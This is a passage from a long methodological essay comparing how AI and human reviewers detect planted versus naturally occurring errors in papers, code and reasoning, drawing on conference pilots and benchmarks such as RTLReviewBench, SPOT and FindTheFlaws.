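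Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a later study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues that compared AI and human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Eight AI models together failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. This supports the AAAI committee members who said that the AI overlooked things a human would have caught. However, these percentages don't account for weaknesses that only the models found, and some of the human criticisms may have been wrong.

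### Later trials

AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference with a revised system. The AI reviews still contain no ratings, and reviewers can see them only after submitting their own.

Joydeep Biswas, who led the AAAI-26 study, is also running an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, rate the reviews without knowing how each was produced. This removes two weaknesses of the AAAI survey, because raters can't favour or punish a review for its label and chance decides who gets help. But the experiment tests people assisted by AI instead of an AI working alone, and a rating still doesn't show what a review missed.

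Before the 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors comments from a Google AI system, shared only with them, and later asked what they had done with the feedback. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that the system gave feedback on about 4,500 papers and that 869 authors answered the survey. Of those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said the system had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. This is better evidence than a satisfaction score, because an author who spends an hour repairing a proof has probably confirmed that it had a gap. But the respondents were volunteers, and the survey doesn't measure how many gaps the system missed.

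All these conferences left acceptance decisions to people. Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI, used AI scores to decide which papers went further. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* reports that three language models scored 253 submissions, and human experts accepted 48 of the 79 that scored highest. The experts never saw the other 174, so the result doesn't show how many good papers the AI scores screened out.

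## AI models tested on planted and natural errors side by side

AI reviewers often do worse on natural errors than on planted ones, but in most comparisons the two sets of errors differ in many other ways too. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, code reviewers had an *F*₁ of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. The planted bugs typically affected about five lines, followed familiar patterns and came one at a time, none of which was true of the real ones. Size alone mattered a great deal, since scores were 15 times lower on large changes. We can't tell from this how far the scores would have fallen if only the origin of the bugs had changed.

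A few experiments keep the task the same and change little except whether the errors are planted or natural. They provide evidence about three claims: that reviewers find planted and natural errors at the same rate, that reviewers rank in the same order on both, and that both are equally useful for training. For example, if every reviewer missed three times as many natural errors as planted ones, the rates would differ but the ranking would stay the same.

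### The same circuit with a real bug or a mutant

Mahmud's hardware study, RTLReviewBench, is the closest match for reviewers. It has three versions of the code for each of 42 small circuits: a correct one, one with a real bug and a mutant. The real bugs are mistakes that Qwen2.5-Coder models made when writing the circuits from their specifications. In some mutants, for example, a plus sign was changed to a minus. As in the main test, the 12 models judged one version at a time, with the specification but without running the code.

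Twelve models each judged 42 circuits, for 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. The models missed 28 of the real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of the mutants (1.8%). They rejected 22% of the correct versions in the test with real bugs and 21% in the test with mutants. The correct code was the same in both tests, so the similar rejection rates suggest that the models were not simply stricter when they judged the mutants.

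Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to catch because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. This is plausible but untested in the study. Some mutants were about as hard to catch as the real bugs. In the full set of 50 mutants, the models missed 5% of those that swapped the two outcomes of a condition and none of those that swapped "and" with "or". A tester who used only the harder kind might have found no gap, although the 5% comes from only six misses.

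The 504 verdicts also cover only 42 circuits, so a few difficult bugs could account for many of the misses. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine real bugs and four mutants, but the gap remains without it, with miss rates of 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for mutants.

### Bugs created by the simulator

Natural errors also need an answer key, and Mahmud's first key had the wrong labels for six circuits. Mahmud identified buggy circuits with a simulator, which models a circuit's behaviour over time and compares its outputs with those of a reference version. Three of the six circuits had the right logic but contained an instruction to delay the output. The delay existed only in the simulation, where it made the output arrive too late for the comparison.

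The other three circuits failed at start-up. One differed from the reference in 2 of 100 comparisons because the simulator had not registered an event at time zero. All 12 models labeled this circuit correct, which was wrong according to the answer key. For the other two, the reference set its output to zero before the first clock tick, which the specification didn't require.

The models accepted these six circuits in 59 of 72 verdicts. Counting those acceptances as misses raised the overall miss rate from 4.3% to 8.2%. It also made the models seem to have a blind spot for circuits from a specially trained code generator, because three of that generator's ten circuits were among the six. Most models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the generator's bugs, but nine of the 12 missed none once Mahmud had removed the faulty cases.

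If the six had stayed in, natural bugs would have looked even harder than mutants for a reason unrelated to reviewing. Planted bugs reduce this risk because the tester knows what changed, but the risk remains if a simulator does the scoring. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to repair 79 circuits with planted bugs. Giving it the specification seemed to lower its success rate from 76% to 65%. When they ignored the simulator's first comparison, the specification raised the rate from 91% to 99%.

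### The same type of bug in real and planted form

Mahmud's design compares planted and real bugs in the same circuit but does not match them by type. The real bugs may have been harder because they were of different types, or because real bugs are harder than planted ones of the same type. An older experiment comes closer to separating these explanations.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studied one type of bug, in which a Python program uses the wrong variable. The researchers trained CuBERT, a small language model for code, to detect bugs of this type that they had planted at random in correct programs. It was close to perfect on new bugs planted the same way. When they replaced the planted bugs in the test with real ones of the same type, taken from programmers' fixes on GitHub, the detection rate fell by 56% and precision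 by 7%.

The mix of bug types can't explain this drop, because there was only one type. Programmers probably confuse variables with similar names or roles, while a random swap often produces code that makes no sense. But the detector had also trained on thousands of random swaps, which gave it an advantage on the planted bugs. Mahmud's general-purpose models did not have this advantage. The 56% is therefore better evidence about detectors trained on planted bugs than about reviewers in general.

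### Models trained to notice inserted mistakes

A model can notice an inserted error more easily than a natural one, even when the two errors are identical. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* while trying to teach small language models to correct themselves. They used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

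The training material consisted of worked solutions, 80% of them correct. The researchers inserted one to four wrong steps into each of the rest. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so that the models would not learn to make mistakes.

Wu and colleagues trained other models on only correct multiplication solutions and studied their mistakes to choose realistic errors. They chose six kinds, such as failing to carry a one or getting a single digit wrong. For Sudoku, half of the inserted errors were invalid moves, and half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

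They then compared inserted errors with natural ones made by the models that had been shown only correct solutions. In both cases, they cut each solution off just after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was the admission.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
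| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors the model corrected fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

The researchers checked whether the inserted errors were unrealistic, which would be the obvious explanation for the result. They took 100 multiplication solutions with a natural error and generated 10,000 inserted errors at the point where the natural error occurred. For each of the three models, at least 95% of the natural errors appeared digit for digit among the inserted ones.

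This is a lenient measure, since one match in 10,000 tries is enough, and Wu and colleagues used it only for multiplication. It therefore can't rule out a poor match as the cause of the fall from 94% to 8% in Sudoku. By a stricter measure, the insertion procedure produced the exact natural error more than 15% of the time for about 70% of Qwen's multiplication errors, but for only about 30% of Gemma's. Qwen also kept much more of its ability to recognise errors, so a closer match may help, though two models are too few to establish this.

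The planted errors also differed from natural errors in where they occurred, since the two matched only in the wrong answers at a given step. In training, the researchers inserted errors at random places, most of which would have been steps the model could do correctly. It could detect such an error because its own answer would have been different. Natural errors occur at steps the model itself tends to get wrong, so it is likely to accept the wrong answer as correct.

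If a model gets 5% of steps wrong and recognises an error only at steps it would have got right, it will catch 95% of errors inserted at random and none of its own. This holds even if the errors inserted at the steps it gets wrong look exactly like natural ones. Real models are not this extreme, but the example shows how a model can catch far fewer natural errors than planted ones even when the two look very similar. Qwen tends to repeat its mistakes, which fits this explanation.

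More elaborate ways of choosing where to insert errors did not help, but Wu and colleagues did not try training on the models' own errors, which would have been the direct test. They did rule out another explanation, that the models couldn't check their work, because recognition still fell to 8% on Sudoku, where moves are easy to check against the rules.

The same thing could happen whenever a model reviews work by itself or by a similar model. A tester who inserts errors at random would overestimate the reviewer, because the reviewer and the author are likely to make the same mistakes. These models were very small, though, and larger ones may be better at noticing that an answer they would have given is wrong.

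### Planted failures that people take for real

Many researchers defend their planted errors by showing that people can't distinguish them from natural ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CORRECT* for failures by teams of AI agents, where one bad step can ruin a long task. They wanted to test how well models locate the decisive error, the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have turned failure into success.

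To plant an error, the researchers start with a run in which the agents succeeded. Software finds the most similar run in a small collection of real failures that people have annotated. GPT-5 then identifies a step in the successful run where a comparable error could occur and rewrites it in the agent's style. The researchers produced more than 2,000 failed runs this way.

Four experts then spent over 120 hours judging an equal mix of planted and real failures. They took 47.1% of the planted failures for real and recognised only 42.3% of the real ones as real, so overall they did slightly worse than chance. The paper also reports that the experts unanimously mistook 52.9% of the planted failures for real ones. This is inconsistent with the 47.1%, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong.

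The experts judged whether a failure looked natural, whereas a reviewer has to find the step that caused it. Even if the experts couldn't tell planted failures from natural ones, a planted error could still be obvious to anyone who checks the arithmetic. An error could also be obviously planted once found, but buried so deep in a long record that few reviewers find it.

Yu and colleagues report how often models located both planted and natural errors, but they did not match the tasks. Without help from their method, the small model Qwen2.5-7B came within one step of the decisive error in 8.6% of one set of real failures and 42.9% of another. On planted failures, its score ranged from 6% on a set of questions that require combining several facts to 64% on a set of science questions. These differences between tasks are large enough to hide almost any effect of planting.

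*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports two separate tests of experts. In one, they correctly diagnosed 81.5% of 65 planted problems that made programs slow. In the other, they had to say which of 24 cases were planted and which were natural. Using both tests is better than using either alone, but a fair comparison of difficulty would also need the experts' success rate on natural problems.

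People can find planted errors more plausible than natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 164 of 196 AI-written student mistakes for human work. They also rated the AI's mistakes as more plausible than real students' mistakes (4.27 against 3.78). The AI's mistakes were tidy examples of one misconception each, and nearly half were wrong conditions. Real students often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach. Because the raters found the tidier mistakes more plausible, a tester who selected errors by plausibility would have ended up with errors less like those students actually make.

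*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably identify its planted bugs. It also tested models on DebugBench to see if its results would carry over to natural bugs, and the models behaved the same way. But GPT-4 had planted the bugs in DebugBench, so the check only compared one kind of planted bug with another.

### Planted bugs that are harder than natural ones

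Planted errors can also be harder than natural ones, as the hand-planted faults in Andrews and colleagues' study were. Sonwane and colleagues compared bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted on purpose with ones it had introduced by accident, and gave three models the same repair task. The table also includes natural bugs from people's code and bugs planted by an earlier method, SWE-smith, which makes small changes to existing functions or tries to undo past improvements.

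| Origin of the bugs | Fixed by GPT-5 | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's code | 68.7% | 63.5% | 32.8% |
| Planted by SWE-smith | 77.5% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Planted by Claude | 67.8% | 54.6% | 13.4% |
| Accidental, by Claude | 53.4% | 41.4% | 18.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 fixed fewer of the bugs planted by Claude than of the natural bugs in people's code, and GPT-4o fixed less than half as many. This is unsurprising, since Claude had been instructed to plant subtle bugs that nobody could reliably find just by reading the code. SWE-smith's planted bugs were easier than natural ones for GPT-5 but harder for GPT-4o, so which kind is harder can depend on the model.

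The comparison is limited because it measures repair rather than detection, and because the natural bugs came from ten projects while the planted ones came from more than a hundred.

These experiments don't support the assumption that planted and natural errors are detected at equal rates. In RTLReviewBench, reviewers missed three times as many natural bugs as mutants, and the gap was much larger for models trained on planted errors. A tester can reverse the gap by deliberately planting errors that are hard to detect. The rates are sometimes equal, as they nearly were when Andrews and colleagues ran test suites on the Space program, but a tester can't know this without also trying natural errors.

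### Whether the ranking stays the same

In the repair experiment, GPT-5 came first, Claude Sonnet 4 second and GPT-4o last on all four kinds of bug. The consistent ranking is encouraging, but GPT-4o was so far behind that it would have come last on almost any test. The gap between the top two was 5 points on people's bugs but 13 on those Claude had planted.

RTLReviewBench allows a comparison of 12 reviewers on the same 42 circuits. Accuracy here includes verdicts on both the buggy and the correct versions.

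| Reviewer | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed | Accuracy, real bugs | Accuracy, mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 0 | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 1 | 0 | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 1 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 0 | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
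| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 82.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0 | 78.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 77.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 4 | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 1 | 70.2% | 71.4% |

The two rankings by accuracy are almost the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. They agree largely because most of the mistakes were rejections of correct code, which was identical in both tests.

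If the reviewers are ranked by missed bugs alone, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only reviewer that missed no real bugs, but it missed one mutant, while o4-mini missed three real bugs and no mutants. These differences are too small to mean much. A tester would need roughly 270 bugs per reviewer, not 42, to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a reviewer that misses 2% of bugs from one that misses 7%. In both tests, though, Llama was by far the most likely to miss bugs.

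The ranking is least trustworthy when one of the reviewers has trained on planted errors. The detector built by He and colleagues would have beaten most competitors on planted bugs but might have lost to many of them on real bugs. CriticGPT still beat human reviewers on natural bugs, but by a smaller margin. So planted errors can probably identify a much weaker reviewer, if none of the candidates has practised on similar errors. The evidence doesn't support using them to choose between two good reviewers with similar scores.

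### Whether planted errors are as good for training

Wu and colleagues taught models to notice mistakes so that they would get more answers right. Training with inserted errors improved multiplication by less than five percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. In Sudoku, two models improved by about ten points and the third did not improve. Tang and colleagues had similarly found that a critic of maths and science solutions got worse after training on inserted errors.

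Planted errors can still be valuable when natural ones are scarce. In a study by He and colleagues, the training data included about 150,000 planted bugs of each type but only 626 real cases of a wrong variable and 872 of a wrong operator. They trained detectors on several combinations of planted and real bugs, then tested each detector on real bugs mixed with correct code in realistic proportions, so bugs were very rare.

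| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: detection rate | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% | 35% | 10% | 49% |
| Real bugs only | 0% | 0% | 48% | 26% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 36% | 6% | 27% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 65% | 14% | 52% | 44% |

After training on planted bugs alone, the detector raised so many false alarms that it would have been useless in practice. When trained only on real bugs, it never reported a wrong variable, probably because it had too few examples to learn from. It did best when trained first on many planted bugs and then on a few real ones mixed into a large amount of correct code.

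The last two rows come closest to a matched test of training value, because they differ only in whether the second-stage bugs were real or planted. For wrong variables, real bugs roughly doubled both precision and the detection rate. For wrong operators, they doubled precision and raised the detection rate from 6% to 44%. A few hundred natural errors therefore improved the model in a way that more planted errors did not, although they were of little use for wrong variables until the model had trained on planted ones.

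Sonwane and colleagues found much smaller differences with a larger model. They first trained Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 successful repairs, after which it fixed 49.9% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. They then added about 1,200 more repairs, using bugs from one source at a time. Bugs that Claude planted deliberately did not raise the score, while bugs from people's code raised it to 50.7% and Claude's accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%.

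The two-point gain from accidental bugs did not carry over to a 14-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same training. How natural a bug is may matter less for training than whether the model can learn anything new from it. For a detector that has to work on real code, the better-supported approach is to use planted errors for most of the training data and save some natural ones for the final stage.

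## Tests built from errors that nobody planted

A tester who worries that planted errors are unlike natural ones can test reviewers on natural errors instead. The tester first has to know where those errors are, which usually means waiting for somebody to notice them. Journals publish corrections and retractions, authors withdraw papers or post corrected versions, and readers point out mistakes on PubPeer, a website for criticising published research. If there is no such record, the tester can pay experts to check the work line by line. The tester then gives a reviewer the uncorrected version and counts how many of the known errors the reviewer reports.

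### A published article with 39 discrepancies

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people in seven countries to check the tables and figures of a published article on stem cell treatment for heart failure for discrepancies, meaning statements or results that can't all be true. For example, the article reported 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, although any percentage of 200 patients must be a multiple of 0.5. It also reported a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as 29.3 instead of 7. The article had passed peer review. After critics complained, the journal had re-examined it and left it in print without telling readers about the discrepancies.

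On average, the readers found only 4.7% of the 39 discrepancies, and 62% found none. The discrepancy they noticed most often was a difference between the two groups of patients before treatment, and 82% of them missed it. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4.

This is far below the roughly 30% of major planted errors that the *BMJ*'s referees reported, but the two tests differ in much more than where the errors came from. Half of Cole's readers were medical students, and those who recorded their time spent a median of 20 minutes. Readers who had published research and spent at least that long found 11.5%. Only 30% of all readers said afterwards that they had looked for discrepancies in both of the article's first two tables, as the researchers had asked, so many of the misses came from people who never did the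 checks.

Natural errors also leave the tester unsure of the answer key. Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies from their long analysis, and their readers found two more. The researchers had also meant to count results that lacked the asterisk marking statistical significance, but their paper's referees persuaded them that it was unfair to expect readers to report these, so they removed most of them. No one can be sure, either, that every error in such a set was an honest mistake. Cole and colleagues note that a wrong percentage can have an innocent cause, such as missing data, but that readers can't tell the cause from the article alone.

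The result also comes from a single article, which the researchers chose because it had so many discrepancies. They expected readers to do even worse on an article with fewer.

### Gaps that peer review left in place

Cole's readers were not refereeing the article for a journal. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (2014), by Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, examined what real referees let through. It covered 93 trial reports from a group of medical journals that publish every submitted version of a paper along with the referees' comments. Pairs of researchers checked the first and final versions against CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and counted how many of the gaps in the first version the authors had filled by the last one.

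| Information | Reports missing it at first | Still missing it at the end | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 46 | 35 | 24% |
| How staff were kept from foreseeing the next patient's treatment | 59 | 50 | 15% |
| Whether the trial was blinded | 57 | 46 | 19% |
| How the sample size was calculated | 41 | 32 | 22% |
| Adequate results for the main outcome | 51 | 51 | 0% |
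| Harms | 62 | 60 | 3% |
| Trial registration | 43 | 21 | 51% |

The number of gaps that authors filled is an imperfect measure of how many the referees noticed. Referees mentioned registration in only 11 manuscripts, but authors added it in 22, so at least half of those additions had another cause, perhaps a request from the journal's staff. In 16 cases, authors made no change after a useful comment from a referee. The sample also includes only papers that the journals published, so it leaves out any with flaws that the referees spotted and thought fatal.

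Even so, referees probably did not notice most of these gaps. In about two thirds of the manuscripts, they commented on neither randomisation nor blinding. Hopewell and colleagues found the gaps in only 15 to 20 minutes per report, but they had a checklist.

The study also recorded the harm a review can do, which a count of detected errors leaves out. Referees asked for extra analyses in 20 manuscripts. In 15 of these, the authors added analyses without telling readers that they had not planned them before the trial, and the researchers judged that this made the report worse.

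### SPOT

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built SPOT, a benchmark for AI reviewers, from PubPeer comments and from papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They had GPT-4o select comments that pointed to a specific place in a paper, which left about 27,000 candidates. They then removed errors that a reader couldn't confirm from the paper alone and all papers from before 2024, which the models were more likely to have seen in training. This left 273 candidates. They kept only the cases in which authors had admitted the error and checked those by hand, which left 91 errors in 83 papers. Authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

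OpenAI's o3 did best, with a detection rate of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. None of the other nine models had a detection rate above 10.1% or a precision above 3.2%.

The precision figures are probably too low, because Son and colleagues counted every report that didn't match a listed error as a false alarm. o3's two scores imply that it made nearly four reports per paper, while most papers had only one listed error. If it had found all 91 errors and made the same number of reports, its precision would still have been only about 29%. Son and colleagues defend their rule with case studies in mathematics and materials science, in which experts found only one real error among the unmatched reports, a wrong unit. But when Bianchi and colleagues had people check GPT-5's objections to published AI papers one by one, most turned out to be right. GPT-5 is newer than o3, and many of the mistakes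 it found were small. The checkers rated only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as more substantive.

The ranking of models on SPOT depends heavily on the mix of errors. With four attempts at each paper, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and less than 5% of the errors in equations and proofs. Duplicated figures initially dominated the collection, and Son and colleagues removed many of them to get a better balance. If they had kept them all, GPT-4.1 might have ranked above o3. So testers who collect natural errors may still have to choose the mix, as testers who plant errors do.

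Newer systems score much higher on part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested systems on only the 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single attempt. The Paper Assistant Tool, the Google system that ICML had offered its authors, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into parts, uses more computing time on the harder ones and combines the results.

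These scores are not comparable with o3's 21.1%. Jayaram and colleagues left out the figures, which o3 couldn't handle, and gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error. They say the original scoring was stricter. With 29 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from about 74% to 96%. Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single check by a model would have caught more than half of these errors before the authors posted their papers. That may be true, but they don't report precision, so we can't tell how many false alarms the authors would have had to read to find the real error.

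### FindTheFlaws

A critic's results on withdrawn papers give little evidence of how well it can check an AI model's own reasoning. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions to hard problems and had experts mark the errors. The collection is meant for research on scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check.

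Only some of the errors are natural. The clearest examples of natural errors are in Adversarial MedQA, a set of 319 medical exam questions with GPT-4's explanations of its answers. The researchers chose the questions so that 80% of the answers were wrong, and two clinicians examined each explanation. The errors in CELS, a set of arguments about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, are partly natural. Models wrote the arguments and experts checked every sentence, but the researchers told the models to argue for both possible answers, so half of the arguments defend a wrong answer. In two sets of science and mathematics solutions, GPT-4 planted the errors and people revised them.

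Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as critics for the version of *FindTheFlaws* presented at AAAI-26. The table shows how often the best model for each set identified the error in a flawed solution or, for CELS, in a flawed sentence.

| Set | Origin of the errors | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | natural | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| CELS, surgery | partly natural | 81.9% | 84.6% |
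| CELS, law | partly natural | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS, Lojban | partly natural | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | planted | 69.1% | not tested |
| Modified TheoremQA (mainly mathematics) | planted | 87.4% | not tested |

The models did about as well on natural errors as on planted ones, but the two sets cover different subjects, and experts had rewritten most of the planted science errors to make them subtler. The clinician's 34.4% measures how often one clinician described the same problem as another. Two competent doctors can object to different parts of a bad explanation, so the figure doesn't show that doctors are poor critics.

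Most of these solutions end in a wrong answer, so a model that can solve the problem itself can detect that there is a mistake without locating it. The researchers also tested models on explanations that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in only 40.1% of these, and the human experts in 26.4%. A critic of research papers will often face this harder task, since it can rarely determine independently whether the conclusion is true.

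### Errors already caught

A natural set contains only errors that somebody has caught, so the hardest ones are missing. The size of the resulting bias depends on how much the chance of being caught differs between types of error. As before, *s* is a type's share of all errors and *d* the reviewer's detection rate on it. Let *c* be the chance that somebody has already caught an error of that type. The reviewer's expected score on the natural set is then

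(*s*₁*c*₁*d*₁ + … + *s*ₖ*c*ₖ*d*ₖ) / (*s*₁*c*₁ + … + *s*ₖ*c*ₖ)

Suppose half of the errors in published papers are easy to find and half are hard, and readers have caught 40% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. An AI reviewer that finds 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones finds 50% of all errors. But it would score 73% on a test built from the errors that readers caught, because nearly nine in ten of those are easy.

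The easiest errors are missing too, at least from sets of published papers, because authors and referees removed them before publication. A natural set therefore covers a middle range of difficulty. Scores on it probably overstate how well a reviewer finds the errors still hidden in the literature, but they could understate how well the same reviewer checks a first draft.

Many errors in published papers remain undetected. Most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed had presumably gone unnoticed until GPT-5 reported them, and Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are finding faults in papers that are decades old. Once people have confirmed such errors, testers can add them to natural sets. The sets would then lean towards errors that AI models can catch, which would inflate the scores of similar models.

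Experts who are asked to annotate errors create the same bias in another way. In 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician arrived at the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked these questions as unreliable and excluded them from the results, which was reasonable, but the clinicians had found these questions the hardest. What the clinicians knew about the test also mattered. Partway through, the researchers told them that the model got only 20% of the questions right. One clinician agreed with the model on 69% of the questions before learning this and 58% afterwards.

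### Cost, vague answer keys and missing controls

Sets of natural errors take a lot of work to build. Son and colleagues kept 83 of about 27,000 candidate papers. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question, so two opinions on all 319 questions would have taken around 300 hours.

One way to get a larger set is to use authors' brief explanations for withdrawing their papers as the answer key. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, collected 1,225 withdrawn papers and tested models on 245 of them. Many explanations are only a few words about a flaw in some lemma or equation, so judge models have to guess whether a reviewer means the same flaw. o3 found the error in 80.4% of the papers when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, and in 50.2% when o3 itself was the judge. Zhang and Abernethy had seen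 Gemini treat an unnumbered equation as the one the authors meant, so they required both judges to agree, which gave 48.2%.

Another source is the corrections that authors make when they post a new version of a paper. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests two AI checkers on mathematics papers with such corrections and reports that they missed about 40% of the listed errors even after eight attempts. The checkers also flagged several unlisted problems per paper, some of which may be real, since the list includes only what the authors disclosed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open language models, describes a similar benchmark, MathErrataBench. Its developers chose natural corrections because inserting errors can produce "esoteric or unnatural errors that would not arise in practice".

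Natural sets also lack a good control for false alarms. A tester who plants errors can use the unaltered paper as a control, but an ordinary published paper may contain errors of its own. A control is needed because some models report errors in nearly every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Google's Gemma 3 answered yes for more than 96% of the articles in every journal. A model like that would also say yes to nearly every retracted paper.

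### Models that have read the correction

A model may identify a paper as wrong without finding the error, because its training data included news of the retraction. It could also look the paper up online, which is why Zhang and Abernethy switched off web search. The Paper Assistant Tool uses Google search to check its findings, and Jayaram and colleagues don't say whether they blocked retraction notices. SPOT uses papers from 2024 onward, which protected it from this problem with the models of early 2025. That protection weakens with each new model, because its training data may include both the papers and their corrections.

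Models seem to remember few retractions. Thelwall gave the three models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted. The models failed to identify 82% to 88% of them as retracted, and usually gave wrong reasons for those they did identify. One reason may be that training data seldom include any mention of the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a search of a large collection of scientific papers used for training. For 79% of a sample of the retracted papers in it, the collection contained no mention of the retraction.

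Training on such a collection exposes a model to the faulty paper but not the correction. This could even make the error harder for the model to detect, if it has learned the paper's claims as facts. Larger models may also memorize more than the three models Thelwall tested.

### Combining planted and natural sets

Planted and natural sets have different weaknesses:

| | Planted errors | Natural errors |
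|---|---|---|
| Mix of types | what the tester plants | what readers notice and authors admit |
| Difficulty | whatever the tester's filters allow | the hardest are missing |
| Wording | may not fit the surrounding text | genuine |
| Answer key | exact for the planted errors | often vague or incomplete |
| What a model could look up | the original paper | the correction |

If a reviewer does well both on tests with planted errors and on tests with errors nobody planted, a flaw in one test is less likely to explain the result. Suppose an editor has no prior reason to prefer either of two reviewers, and the better reviewer scores higher on each kind of test 80% of the time. After one test, the editor can be 80% confident that the higher scorer is better. If the same reviewer scores higher on both tests, and the tests go wrong independently, the editor's confidence should rise to 0.64 / (0.64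 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the tests always go wrong together, it stays at 80%.

Teo and colleagues' system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, but identified the authors' stated error in only 16.1% of withdrawn papers, or 26.1% when the judge also accepted similar problems. Either score alone would be misleading about how many errors the system finds. But the system ranked first of four on both tests, and the tests have different flaws. Some planted contradictions are awkwardly worded, and the answer key for withdrawn papers is vague, so neither flaw alone can explain both leads. The consistent ranking is good evidence that the system was better than its competitors, though part of its advantage came from running on a different model.

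The order of the other systems was less stable. On withdrawn papers, the system called AI Reviewer came second when the judge required an exact match, but AgentReview came second when the judge also accepted similar problems.

A model's score can also differ between two natural sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1% of the errors in SPOT and 39.2% of those in Zhang and Abernethy's withdrawn papers. It scored between the two, at 19.8%, on the planted errors in FLAWS, the benchmark by Xi and colleagues. The sets differ in subject, scoring and the number of reports they allow, so a tester can't treat the score on any one natural set as the true rate and use it to correct a score on planted errors.

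Agreement between the two kinds of test is also weaker evidence than the 94% in the example suggests, because planted and natural sets share some weaknesses. Both usually rely on judge models and favour errors that are easy to locate and hard to dispute. Son and colleagues excluded errors that the papers' authors had not admitted, and only six of the 91 they kept concern statistics or experimental design. A reviewer could do well on both kinds of test and still be poor at recognising a badly designed study.

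## Errors that cannot be planted

A tester can turn a right number into a wrong one in seconds, but can't turn a well-designed study into a badly designed one by editing a sentence. Other errors are out of reach because nobody has yet noticed that they are errors. This suggests an objection to planted-error tests that applies however many errors they use:

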